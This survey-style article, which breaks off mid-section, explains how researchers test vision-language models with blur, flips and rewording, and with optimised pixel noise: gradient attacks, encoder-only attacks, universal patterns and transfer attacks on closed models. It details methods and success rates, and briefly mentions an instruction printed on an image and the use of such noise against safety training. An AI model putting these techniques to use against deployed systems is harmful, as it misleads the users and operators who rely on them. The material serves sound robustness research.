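# Adversarial and non-adversarial perturbations for testing the robustness of vision-language models

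## What is a vision-language model, and what counts as perturbing its input?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and produces either text or a score for how well the image and text match. People use VLMs to search photo collections, describe pictures, read documents and answer questions about a scene. Researchers test the robustness of these models by changing the input in a way that should not change the correct answer, then checking whether the model still gives that answer. They compute some changes for a particular model, adjusting pixel values until it answers incorrectly. They choose other changes in advance, without reference to any model, such as blurring every image, tilting it by a few degrees or rewording the question.

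### Paired encoders, fused models and generative models

The experiments use three designs of vision-language model. The simplest processes the image and text separately until the last step. CLIP, the standard example, has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, of the same length. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosines of the N true pairings and lower those of the N² − N false ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion false pairings per step. To classify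 a photograph, a user writes one text per class and picks the class whose text scores highest.

The cosine between a finished image vector and a finished text vector captures little about how particular words relate to particular parts of the image. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju et al., 2021) therefore introduces ALBEF, a model with a third encoder on top of the image and text encoders. This encoder has six layers, and in each one the text vectors take information from the image vectors through cross-attention, a learned weighting of which image regions matter for which word. A final layer outputs the probability that the image and text belong together. ALBEF also computes a CLIP-style similarity before the fusion, so a tester can target either score.

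Generative models, the third design, pass the image vectors to a large language model, which writes an answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual three modules: a vision encoder, a small network that converts its output, and the language model. LLaVA-1.5, an older model still used in many robustness tests, has the same structure. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced this model, which joins a CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images to a language model through a two-layer connector. According to *Imp* (2024), training changed the connector and the language model but kept the encoder frozen. LLaVA-1.5 therefore contains an unaltered, publicly available CLIP encoder, which anyone can study separately from the rest of the model.

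Not every current model has a separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that replaces the encoder with a single matrix multiplication applied to raw blocks of pixels.

### One image and one question, step by step

An example in *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) pairs a photograph 1,152 pixels wide and 750 high with the question "How many white stripes are on the left shoe?" The correct answer is four. The paper also describes the encoder of Qwen3.8, a recent relative of Qwen3-VL.

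First the software resizes the image to fit the model's grid. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains that Qwen models since Qwen2-VL resize the whole image and vary the number of vectors with its size in small steps, while InternVL models add whole tiles at a time. Gemma 3 resizes every image to a square of 896 × 896 pixels, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that this can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Gemma 4 preserves the proportions. For an image of height H and width W and a limit of N vectors, it multiplies each side by √(N · 48² / (H · W)) and rounds the result down to a multiple of 48 pixels.

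Qwen3.8 then divides the resized image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each containing 768 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and projects each patch to a vector. The encoder's layers combine information from these vectors across the whole image. A merging step then turns each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token, a vector that represents 32 × 32 pixels. An 800 × 800 image yields about 625 tokens, and the shoe photograph yields roughly 840. Gemma 3 compresses the image more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the model starts with 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and averages them down to 256 tokens.

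Finally, the model joins the visual tokens and the embeddings of the question's words into one sequence, and the language model generates an answer token by token. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual part of that sequence always has 576 vectors, one for each cell of a 24 × 24 grid.

The model answered "three" for the shoe, whose stripes fell across only two tokens. When the AllSpark Team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, which adds no information, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model answered "four". The position of a detail on the grid also matters. Moving a 14-pixel pattern from the centre of one token to the centre of the next cut the similarity of the first token's final vector to its original by about a third. This is a plausible reason why edits invisible to a person can change an answer.

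Closed models also resize images. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) lists token budgets per image of 8,192 for GPT-6.1, 4,784 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1,090 for Gemini 4. In its worked example, fitting an engineering drawing 11,236 pixels wide into 2,500 tokens shrinks the drawing's 74-pixel symbols to about 13 pixels, less than half a token across. A tester who edits an image before sending it therefore has only indirect control over what reaches the encoder.

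### The tasks

Three tasks are common. In retrieval, the model ranks captions by how well they match an image, or images by how well they match a caption, and it fails when the correct match drops from the top of the list. In captioning, the model writes a description of an image. In visual question answering, it answers a question about an image, often by choosing among lettered options. Paired encoders handle retrieval and classification, while generative models mostly handle captioning and question answering. Li and colleagues adapted ALBEF to both retrieval and question answering.

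Question answering is the easiest task to score, because a short answer is right or wrong. Captioning allows many correct outputs for one image, so a tester needs a rule to decide whether a new caption is a failure or just a different wording.

### The correct answer must survive the change

A perturbation is a change to an input that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, define a change t as answer-preserving if a*, the correct answer to question q about image x, is also the correct answer to q about the changed image t(x). Their examples include crops that keep the relevant region, masks over the background, mild brightness changes and small rotations. They describe these as answer-preserving by construction, which is slightly too strong, because an automatic rule picks the region to keep and can pick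 the wrong one.

The condition applies to the image and the question together. Suppose a photograph shows a lamp above a table, and a tester turns it upside down. The answer to "What colour is the lamp?" stays the same, so the flip is a legitimate perturbation for that question. But the answer to "What is at the top of the picture?" changes from the lamp to the table, so a scorer using the original answer key would mark a correct reply wrong.

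Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) give a clear example in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes to the question "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" Shifting the image two pixels to the left, with the edge wrapped around to the other side, changed the answer to no. Rewording the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" also produced a no, although neither change affected the number of butterflies.

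Rotating an image can change the correct answer to a question about it, so the same researchers had another model sort their questions into those whose answer depends on orientation ("Is the turtle sculpture facing left…?") and those whose answer does not ("Is the man wearing a gray suit?"). They then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers changed more often in the orientation-dependent group, as they should. But a considerable number also changed in the other group, and only those changes are evidence of fragility.

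Other tests do not separate perturbations that change the correct answer from those that preserve it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of image distortion to two question sets without changing the questions or answer keys. On MMBench, a multiple-choice set that depends heavily on the image, a vertical flip lowered nine models' scores by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and a horizontal flip lowered them by 6.9. A flip may have changed the correct answer to questions that depend on left, right, top or bottom, so an unknown part of both drops is probably not model error.

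A test can also deliberately break the condition that the correct answer stays the same. *VisualFLIP* (2026) pairs each image with a slightly edited version that changes the correct answer to the same question, for instance by changing a printed value. The model fails if its answer doesn't change. Zheng and Kurban use a similar control, cropping out the evidence to see whether the model's support for its answer falls. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, a model that ignored the image would give the same answer under every image perturbation, so it would pass tests of stability but fail these.

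### The budget

For optimised noise, testers enforce the condition by setting a budget ε, the largest change they allow to any colour value of a pixel, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 255. If ε = 8 and a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 250, the tester may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 242 to 255, where the scale ends. Each value changes by at most about 3% of the full range. But a 336 × 336 image has 338,688 values, and the tester may raise or lower each one independently.

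If δ is the whole pattern of changes, the constraint is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest entry in δ. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that other norms are possible, including one that limits how many values change but not by how much.

When ε is small, the correct answer very likely stays the same, because a person can hardly see the difference. But ε isn't suitable for comparing all kinds of perturbation. Flipping an image can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255, and still leave the colour of the lamp clear. Rotation is measured in degrees, and blur has its own scale of strength.

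### Aim, access and scores

An untargeted perturbation is meant to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted one is meant to cause a specific wrong answer that the tester has chosen. Jain and colleagues write both as optimisation problems. Let F be the model and L a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from a given answer. In the untargeted case, the tester looks for the δ within budget that maximises L(F(x + δ), y_true), where y_true is the correct answer. In the targeted case, the tester instead minimises L(F(x + δ), y_target), where y_target is the chosen wrong answer. This is usually harder because the model must produce one particular output.

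White-box access means the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients to find whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Black-box access means the tester can only send inputs and receive outputs. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, which applies when a tester uses only the public encoder of a model like LLaVA-1.5. Without the weights, a tester can query the model repeatedly and adjust the input, or can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and then try it on the target. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) makes the same distinction between query-based and transfer-based methods for image-text matching models. Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

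The two most common scores are the accuracy drop and the attack success rate (ASR). The accuracy drop is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on perturbed inputs, in percentage points. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the clean MMBench questions correctly and 60.0% under the distortion that lowered its accuracy most, a drop of 30.2 points. The ASR is the share of perturbed inputs that produce the failure the tester defined. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before a change and 60 after it, and no wrong answer becomes right, the accuracy drop is 20 points. The ASR is 25% if the tester counts only the 80 questions the model originally got right, and 20% if the tester counts all 100.

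### Two ways to sort perturbations

Perturbations differ in what the tester changes (the image, the text or both) and in how much the tester uses a model to construct the change. These two properties are independent, so every combination is possible.

| Use of a model | Image | Text | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | blur, flip, small shift | rewording, translation | shifted image with reworded question |
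| Trying variants | worst of a list of edits | worst of several rewordings | worst pairing from the two lists |
| Searching parameters | noise adjusted according to the model's outputs | word swaps guided by the outputs | both searches in alternation |
| Following gradients | optimised pixel noise | words chosen by gradient | noise and wording optimised together |

Moving from the first row to the second only requires selecting among edits, and the effect is large. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied 27 mild edits to each image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one question set, 7% of the individual edits changed the answer, but 36% of the images had at least one edit that did. If each edit had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, about 86% of the images would have had at least one such edit, so the failures are concentrated in a minority of images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026)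 reports a similar share, 37.6% of images, for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B on another set. Both figures include any answers that changed from wrong to right.

Saxena and colleagues select perturbations more coarsely. For each model, they report the worst-case drop, which comes from applying the most harmful of 133 settings to all images. This drop is 30.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, but about three quarters of the low-severity distortions lower the model's score by one point or less.

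In the third row, the tester varies some quantity and uses the model's responses to guide the choice. That quantity can be a single number. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) placed a grid pattern on a 448-pixel canvas, sent it to GPT-4o and varied the cell size. Performance dipped at cell sizes of 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels, and this 14-pixel spacing implied that the model's resized input is 32 patches wide. On canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, the spacing was 15, 16 and 17 pixels, as expected for an input 32 patches wide. The tester can also vary every pixel. Query-based methods typically change the input slightly, record how the output changes and estimate the gradient from the difference, according to *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026).

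Testers in the last row compute the gradient directly, but they don't have to compute it through the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes gradients through the vision encoder alone, which saves memory and time. A transfer attack uses the gradients of a surrogate rather than the model under test, so it also belongs in the last row even though its target is a black box.

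Researchers apply the word "adversarial" to different ranges of this scale. The formal definitions in the two surveys describe an optimisation, which covers the last two rows. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their 27 edits non-adversarial, although some of them print an instruction such as "You must answer 'I don't know'" across the picture. Saxena and colleagues set out to study ordinary distortions without an attacker, but they use the word to describe how much damage a change does, not how it was made. They call two distortions "truly adversarial" because Qwen3-VL-4B did worse with the distorted image than with no image at all. On the question set concerned, MMMU-Pro, having the image raised this model's score by only 7.1 points, so a slightly larger drop was enough to meet that criterion.

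An optimised perturbation is a change computed to make a model fail, using the model's gradients, its outputs or a surrogate model. A model-agnostic manipulation is a change the tester fixed without reference to any model. Picking the worst of many fixed edits for each image falls between the two, because the edits are model-agnostic but the choice among them depends on how the model responds. A failure rate obtained this way means little unless the tester also reports how many edits were tried.

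## How is image noise optimised when the model's gradients are available?

A tester with white-box access optimises untargeted noise by looking for the pattern δ within the budget ε that maximises the loss L(x + δ). No formula gives the best δ for a neural network, so testers search for a good one in small steps, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent

One step of PGD, as Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos write it in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), is

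xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The tester runs the model on the current image xₜ and computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and each pixel value moves by the same step α in its direction. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest limit and keeps every value between 0 and 255. The tester repeats this with a new gradient each time, from five to several hundred times.

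Take again the red value of 120 with a budget of 8, which may range from 112 to 128. Suppose the step is 3 and the search starts from a random point in the range, 118. With invented gradients, the value could move like this:

| Step | Gradient | Sign | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0021 | + | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | +0.0004 | + | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | −0.0010 | − | 121 | 121 |
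| 4 | +0.0017 | + | 124 | 124 |
| 5 | +0.0025 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 6 | +0.0012 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 7 | +0.0009 | + | 131 | 128 |

The gradient can change sign, as in step 3, because all the other pixel values have moved in the meantime.

When the budget limits how much each value can change, the sign step is the best small step, even though it ignores the size of the gradient. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i and δᵢ is the change to that value, the loss rises by about the sum of all gᵢδᵢ. When no δᵢ may exceed α in size, that sum is largest if every value moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Suppose each of the 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 colour image has a gradient of size 0.00001 per colour level. Moving every value by one level in the right direction raises the loss by about 3.4. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, this divides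 the probability by about 30. If the directions were random, the effects on the loss would almost cancel out.

An older technique, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. Fox and colleagues reproduce its best-known example, in which an image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after each pixel value was changed by less than two levels. The sum above is accurate only for small moves, so PGD recomputes the gradient after each one. The standard reference for PGD, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also uses it during training. PGD finds a damaging change to each training image, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

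PGD can stall before it reaches the worst perturbation. A successful run proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but the search can miss one that exists if it is too short or its step size is badly chosen.

Resizing is a practical obstacle because the gradient has to pass back through it to reach the original pixels. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, therefore rewrote each model's image preparation as a differentiable function. They also replaced clipping with the formula δ = ε · tanh(r). Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the search can adjust r freely while the noise δ stays between −ε and ε.

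### What the loss measures

The tester can define the loss on the model's answer or on the vectors inside the model. An end-to-end objective uses the answer. For a question q and a correct answer y made of several tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x + δ, q)

To raise the loss, the tester needs the question, the correct answer y and the weights of the whole model. Each step backpropagates the gradient through both the language model and the vision encoder. In the targeted version, the tester replaces y with a chosen text and lowers the loss instead.

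This loss can be low even when the model would not write the text on its own, because the tester supplies the earlier words at each position (teacher forcing). In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) optimised noise on 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut.", with a noise budget of 16 and two stages of 500 steps each. The first-stage loss fell below 0.5 on 47 images, but for nine of these the model's own description still did not mention a coconut. A tester therefore has to check what the model writes freely, whatever the loss.

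Their explanation of the gap is doubtful. They report that the token for "coconut", after a supplied "A", ranked exactly 3,488th of 152,064 for every image, with and without noise, and they take this to be a constant of the architecture. An identical rank across 200 different photographs more likely means that the image did not affect the measurement. The rank is also hard to reconcile with a loss near zero, because a token at that rank has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, which by itself would keep the average loss over the three-token caption above 2.7.

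Encoder objectives require the vision encoder's weights but no question, answer or language model. Let f(x) stand for the vectors that the encoder produces from image x. The tester can push the embedding away from its clean value by minimising the cosine similarity between f(x + δ) and f(x). This search cannot start at the clean image, because the similarity is already at its maximum there and the gradient is zero. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* therefore first adds random noise about a millionth of the colour range in size. The tester can instead pull the embedding towards a target by choosing a second image and minimising the distance between f(x + δ) and that image's vectors.

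Testers can also disturb the model's intermediate layers. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) pushed the vectors at every layer of both the encoder and the language model away from their clean values. Each matrix inside the model stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it almost to nothing in others. A second term in the loss moved the vectors towards the shrinking directions, so that information about the image was lost as it passed through the model. With 1,000 steps on each of 100 images, this method changed the output of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 more than six alternatives did, including an end-to-end loss. The advantage was large on Qwen2.5-VL but very small on Gemma 3, where the similarity between the clean and perturbed outputs fell at most 3% further than under the best alternative. The noise budgets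 ranged from about 0.5 to 1.3 colour levels. The lowest budgets are smaller than the spacing between values in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture could erase much of the noise.

### Attacking only the vision encoder

The encoder is a small part of most generative models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports that it holds 18% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.6% in FastVLM-7B. Leaving out the language model cut memory use on an 80-gigabyte graphics card from 44–47% to 13–16%. For Qwen2.5-VL, optimising one image without the language model took about 100 seconds, while the search through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

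Encoder noise can also harm several tasks at once, because the language model uses the same visual vectors to write captions and answer questions. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo-9B. It ran 100 steps of PGD, with a step size of 1, through the CLIP encoder on 500 images to minimise the similarity between clean and perturbed vectors. At a budget of 4, the average caption score on COCO photos fell from 104.8 to 5.8 on CIDEr, which rewards phrases shared with human-written captions. At the same budget, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, and from 66.2% to 36.3% on VQAv2, which asks general questions. A budget of 2 still lowered the CIDEr score to 9.8.

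Mei and colleagues report these results as relative losses of 94.5%, 75.7% and 45.2%, the smallest being for VQAv2. In percentage points, however, VQAv2 accuracy fell more than TextVQA accuracy (29.9 against 25.2). They suggest that question answering depends less on the image than captioning does, and found that the model's output tokens attended more to the question in VQAv2 than to the instruction in captioning. Some of the remaining 36% accuracy on VQAv2 may come from questions that a model can answer from the wording alone.

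Their most useful experiment compares noise made for one task with its effect on others. For the end-to-end noise they used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The scores are for LLaVA-1.5-7B at a budget of 4:

| Noise | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| End-to-end, made for captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| End-to-end, made for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
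| End-to-end, made for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

End-to-end noise did the most damage on the question set it was made for, and a good part of it carried over to other tasks. Encoder noise did more damage everywhere else, even on captions, where it was stronger than the end-to-end noise made for captions. A perfect end-to-end search would do at least as well on its own objective as any other noise within the budget, so Auto-PGD had evidently not found the optimum. A stronger end-to-end method, which combines several attacks, lowered the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero.

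That stronger method took 41.9 hours on COCO. Mei and colleagues claim theirs is eight times faster, but that figure comes from a 5.3-hour run with twice their usual budget and half the steps. Their standard run took 8.5 hours, which is about five times faster. Adding the language model's internal vectors to the objective nearly quadrupled the running time and hardly changed the captions. The score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, a second photo collection.

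The choice of which vectors to attack matters a great deal. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image, which it uses for matching, and one vector for each patch. LLaVA-1.5 uses only the patch vectors. When Mei and colleagues attacked the summary vector alone, the caption score stayed at 25.5, compared with 7.1 for the patch vectors. Measuring the change by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity left the score at 39.6. They also prove that if the connector is a single matrix W, a change of size Δ in the encoder's output reaches the language model with a size of at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W. They measured σ at 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The measured caption scores are much better evidence of the attack's effect, because LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer connector, to which the proof does not strictly apply, and a change in the vectors does not guarantee a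 change in the answer.

### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* tested encoder noise on four newer models, with both untargeted and targeted goals. The researchers paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a random target photograph and ran 50 steps. A small language model then judged whether the one-sentence description of the perturbed image differed from that of the original (untargeted) or matched that of the target (targeted). The noise budgets were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of the colour range, or about 13, 26 and 51 levels.

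| Model | Untargeted ASR, ε ≈ 13 | Targeted ASR, ε ≈ 13 | Targeted ASR, ε ≈ 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Destroying a description is clearly much easier than replacing it with a particular one. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. The smallest budget is three times the larger one in *VEAttack*, and the largest is a fifth of the colour range, which is hard to call imperceptible. The researchers don't report how often the judge finds a difference between two descriptions of an unperturbed image. They call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted noise, yet untargeted noise changed its description 93% of the time, so its encoder is hardly stable. They also describe the method as an iterative form of FGSM, but the printed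 algorithm multiplies the raw gradient by the step size without taking its sign. If the experiments followed the printed version, the step length depended on the size of each model's gradients, and steps that were too short could explain some of the low targeted rates.

Zhang and colleagues had much more success with smaller budgets by matching the visual tokens one by one. They resized the target photograph to match the source's size, so that both produced the same grid of tokens, and moved each source token towards the target token at the same position. They tested 469 pairs of COCO images and counted an attack as successful only if the model named the target object, confirmed its presence and denied that the source object was there. Qwen3-VL-8B met all three conditions for 8.7% of the pairs at a budget of 2, 38.2% at 4 and 72% at 16.

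For comparison, they optimised noise end to end to make the model answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's name. This noise met the three conditions for about 24% of the pairs at a budget of 4, and larger budgets, up to 16, did not improve the result. It beat the token method only on the question it was optimised for, and usually failed when the prompt asked for a one-sentence description. The end-to-end loss rewards the target's name but has no term for removing the source object from the visual tokens.

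Many failures under the strict test were partial successes. At a budget of 4, the token method made the model confirm the target in 80.6% of cases. In one example, Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the source image's sunlit stone steps. But on LLaVA-1.5, the method failed to converge within 500 steps.

### How a weak search can make a model look robust

Fox and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision, which has a larger encoder and passes visual information to the language model through cross-attention layers. They ran untargeted end-to-end PGD on 500 VQAv2 questions with budgets from 2 to 255. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.4% at a budget of 2, to 76.8% at 16 and to 51.4% at 255. Llama's fell from 42.8% to 32.4% at a budget of 4, but was 36.2% at 16 and 37.4% at 128. They conclude that Llama appears more robust, especially to large perturbations,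 because it lost less accuracy.

The evidence for this is weak. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on VQAv2, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts or image preparation caused Llama's low starting accuracy. A model that starts with fewer correct answers also has fewer to lose. Llama's accuracy also recovered at larger budgets. Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 4 is also allowed at 128, so the worst case cannot become milder as the budget grows. Any recovery beyond sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at 3 to 4 points, therefore means that the search missed more damaging perturbations. At a budget of 255, the tester may replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%.

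A comparison with *VEAttack* shows how much the search matters. On the same LLaVA model and question set, with the same budget of 2, the encoder noise in *VEAttack* lowered accuracy by 34.1 points, from 75.6% to 41.5%, while Fox and colleagues measured a drop of 7.0 points. Fox and colleagues took five steps of half a colour level at this budget, whereas *VEAttack* took 100 steps of a full level. Their loss formula also includes the image and the question but no answer, so the gradient may not have pointed towards wrong answers. Their scoring was lenient too, accepting any reply that contained a reference answer, even inside another word. If the reference was "no", the reply "it is not clear" would count as correct because "not" contains "no".

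### The same noise under prompts in other languages

End-to-end noise is computed with a particular text, but it can also harm a model's output in other languages. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied PALO and PARROT, two multilingual models related to LLaVA. They used 100 steps of Auto-PGD with a budget of 8 to raise the loss on the correct caption in one language, then asked for captions in the others. A language model compared each output with a reference caption in the same language. Noise computed with one language lowered the quality of both short captions and longer descriptions in all the others. For example, noise computed with Bengali text harmed output in English and French.

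When they scored only English captions, noise made with English text did the most damage. Noise made with Chinese or another language with ample training data also did a lot, and noise from languages with less training data did less. Both models use a CLIP encoder whose vectors serve every language, which plausibly explains why the damage carries across languages and agrees with the transfer between tasks in *VEAttack*. This also fits the narrower effect Zhang and colleagues found for their end-to-end noise, since making a model assert one particular thing under every prompt requires much more precise control than corrupting the visual vectors, which hurts any prompt. Malik and colleagues, among others, have also used such optimisation to attack models' safety training.

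### One pattern for many images

All the noise described so far belongs to a single image. A universal perturbation is one pattern δ that a tester adds unchanged to any image. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that one pattern could make a classifier mislabel most images. To compute it, the tester maximises the average loss over a training set,

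(1/n) Σ L(xᵢ + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each step averages the gradients from a batch of images and uses the result to update the shared pattern. Gradient components specific to one image tend to cancel out in the average, while those common to many images add up. The method can work only if such common components exist, and its success suggests that a network's decision boundaries have a similar orientation around many images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* computes the pattern on a surrogate model's image encoder, so the same pattern can be used against models with and without a fusion encoder.

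*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that turns a written instruction into a noise pattern without using the image it will be added to. The paper compares these patterns with those of six earlier methods on CLIP encoders that were not used in the optimisation. DarkLLM and the best earlier method, X-Transfer, both reached an average ASR of 76.5% over seven classification sets. When the task was to find the right caption for an image, DarkLLM reached 62.9% and X-Transfer 59.7%, but neither exceeded 21% on generative captioning. The surrogate made a large difference. One of the earlier methods averaged 37.7% on classification with a convolutional surrogate and 64.0% with a transformer. A universal pattern takes a long optimisation over a whole dataset, but after that it only has to be added to each new image.

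## Does noise optimised on open models also fool closed ones?

The weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini aren't public, so outsiders can't compute the gradients that PGD needs. A transfer attack takes its gradients from open surrogate models instead. With a budget of 16, the best current methods make closed models describe a photograph as something else in at least about half of attempts. They fail on OpenAI's GPT-6 models at least four times out of five when the budget is 4.

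### What open and closed models have in common

The methods in this section are all targeted. The tester picks a source photograph x and a target photograph t, and looks for noise that makes a closed model describe x as if it were t. With surrogate encoders f₁ to f_M, the basic problem is to maximise

(1/M) Σₘ cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The closed model then describes both the perturbed image and the target. Another language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating reaches a threshold. Some papers set the threshold at 0.3 and others at 0.5, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

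Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that noise transfers between models because their encoders all have to learn to recognise the main objects in a picture, whatever data a company uses. Noise that contains recognisable features of the target object should therefore affect many models, including ones the tester has never seen.

Transfer doesn't seem to require the target model to contain a copy or close relative of a public encoder, though that might be why closed models are vulnerable. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) optimised noise on five open encoders and tried it on Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate vision encoder. The ASR was 77.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B, which has one.

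Transfer often fails because the noise fits the surrogates too closely. High similarity on a surrogate can come from quirks of its encoder that no other model shares. Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching source and target, and the one that reached the highest similarity on the surrogates had the lowest ASR on closed models. Shahgir and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to generate noise. A network with 39.1 million parameters matched the target better on the surrogates than one with 9.8 million, but fooled other models less often (50.8% against 53.4%).

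### From whole images to random crops

AttackVLM (2023) optimises the basic objective on a single surrogate, comparing the embedding of the whole source image with that of the whole target. The paper introducing it showed that matching an image to another image works better than matching it to a text. But when Li and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 with a budget of 16, its ASR was between 0% and 2%. These low rates also show that the judge seldom finds a match by chance.

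The noise that failed on closed models had no visible structure, and its values were spread almost uniformly over the permitted range. It damaged the image without adding anything recognisable, and the models sometimes described the result with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Among AttackVLM's failures, 6% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 45% of Gemini's used such words. For two other early methods, the share on Gemini was about 75%.

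M-Attack, the method Li and colleagues propose, changes one thing in each optimisation step. It takes a new random crop covering between half and all of the source image, enlarges it to full size and matches it to the target or to a crop of the target. Because the noise has to work across different crops, it can't depend on the exact layout of the whole image, and shapes from the target gradually appear in it, especially near the centre, which most crops include. Cropping and enlarging probably also make the noise more robust to the unknown resizing inside a closed model.

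With 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack had an attack success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5, at a threshold of 0.3. Cropping the source image was essential, but cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the source, which also hides part of it, worked fairly well, but varying its colours did not.

M-Attack also averages the objective over three surrogate CLIP encoders, with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. This favours features that all three encoders respond to. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoders also complement each other, with small patches producing fine detail and large ones the overall structure. Using a single encoder lowered the ASR by about 40%.

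An attack can count as a success under this scoring even if the model's description matches only part of the target. Li and colleagues had people label each target with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". Only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 3% of Claude's contained all the keywords.

### Matching parts of the image to parts of the target

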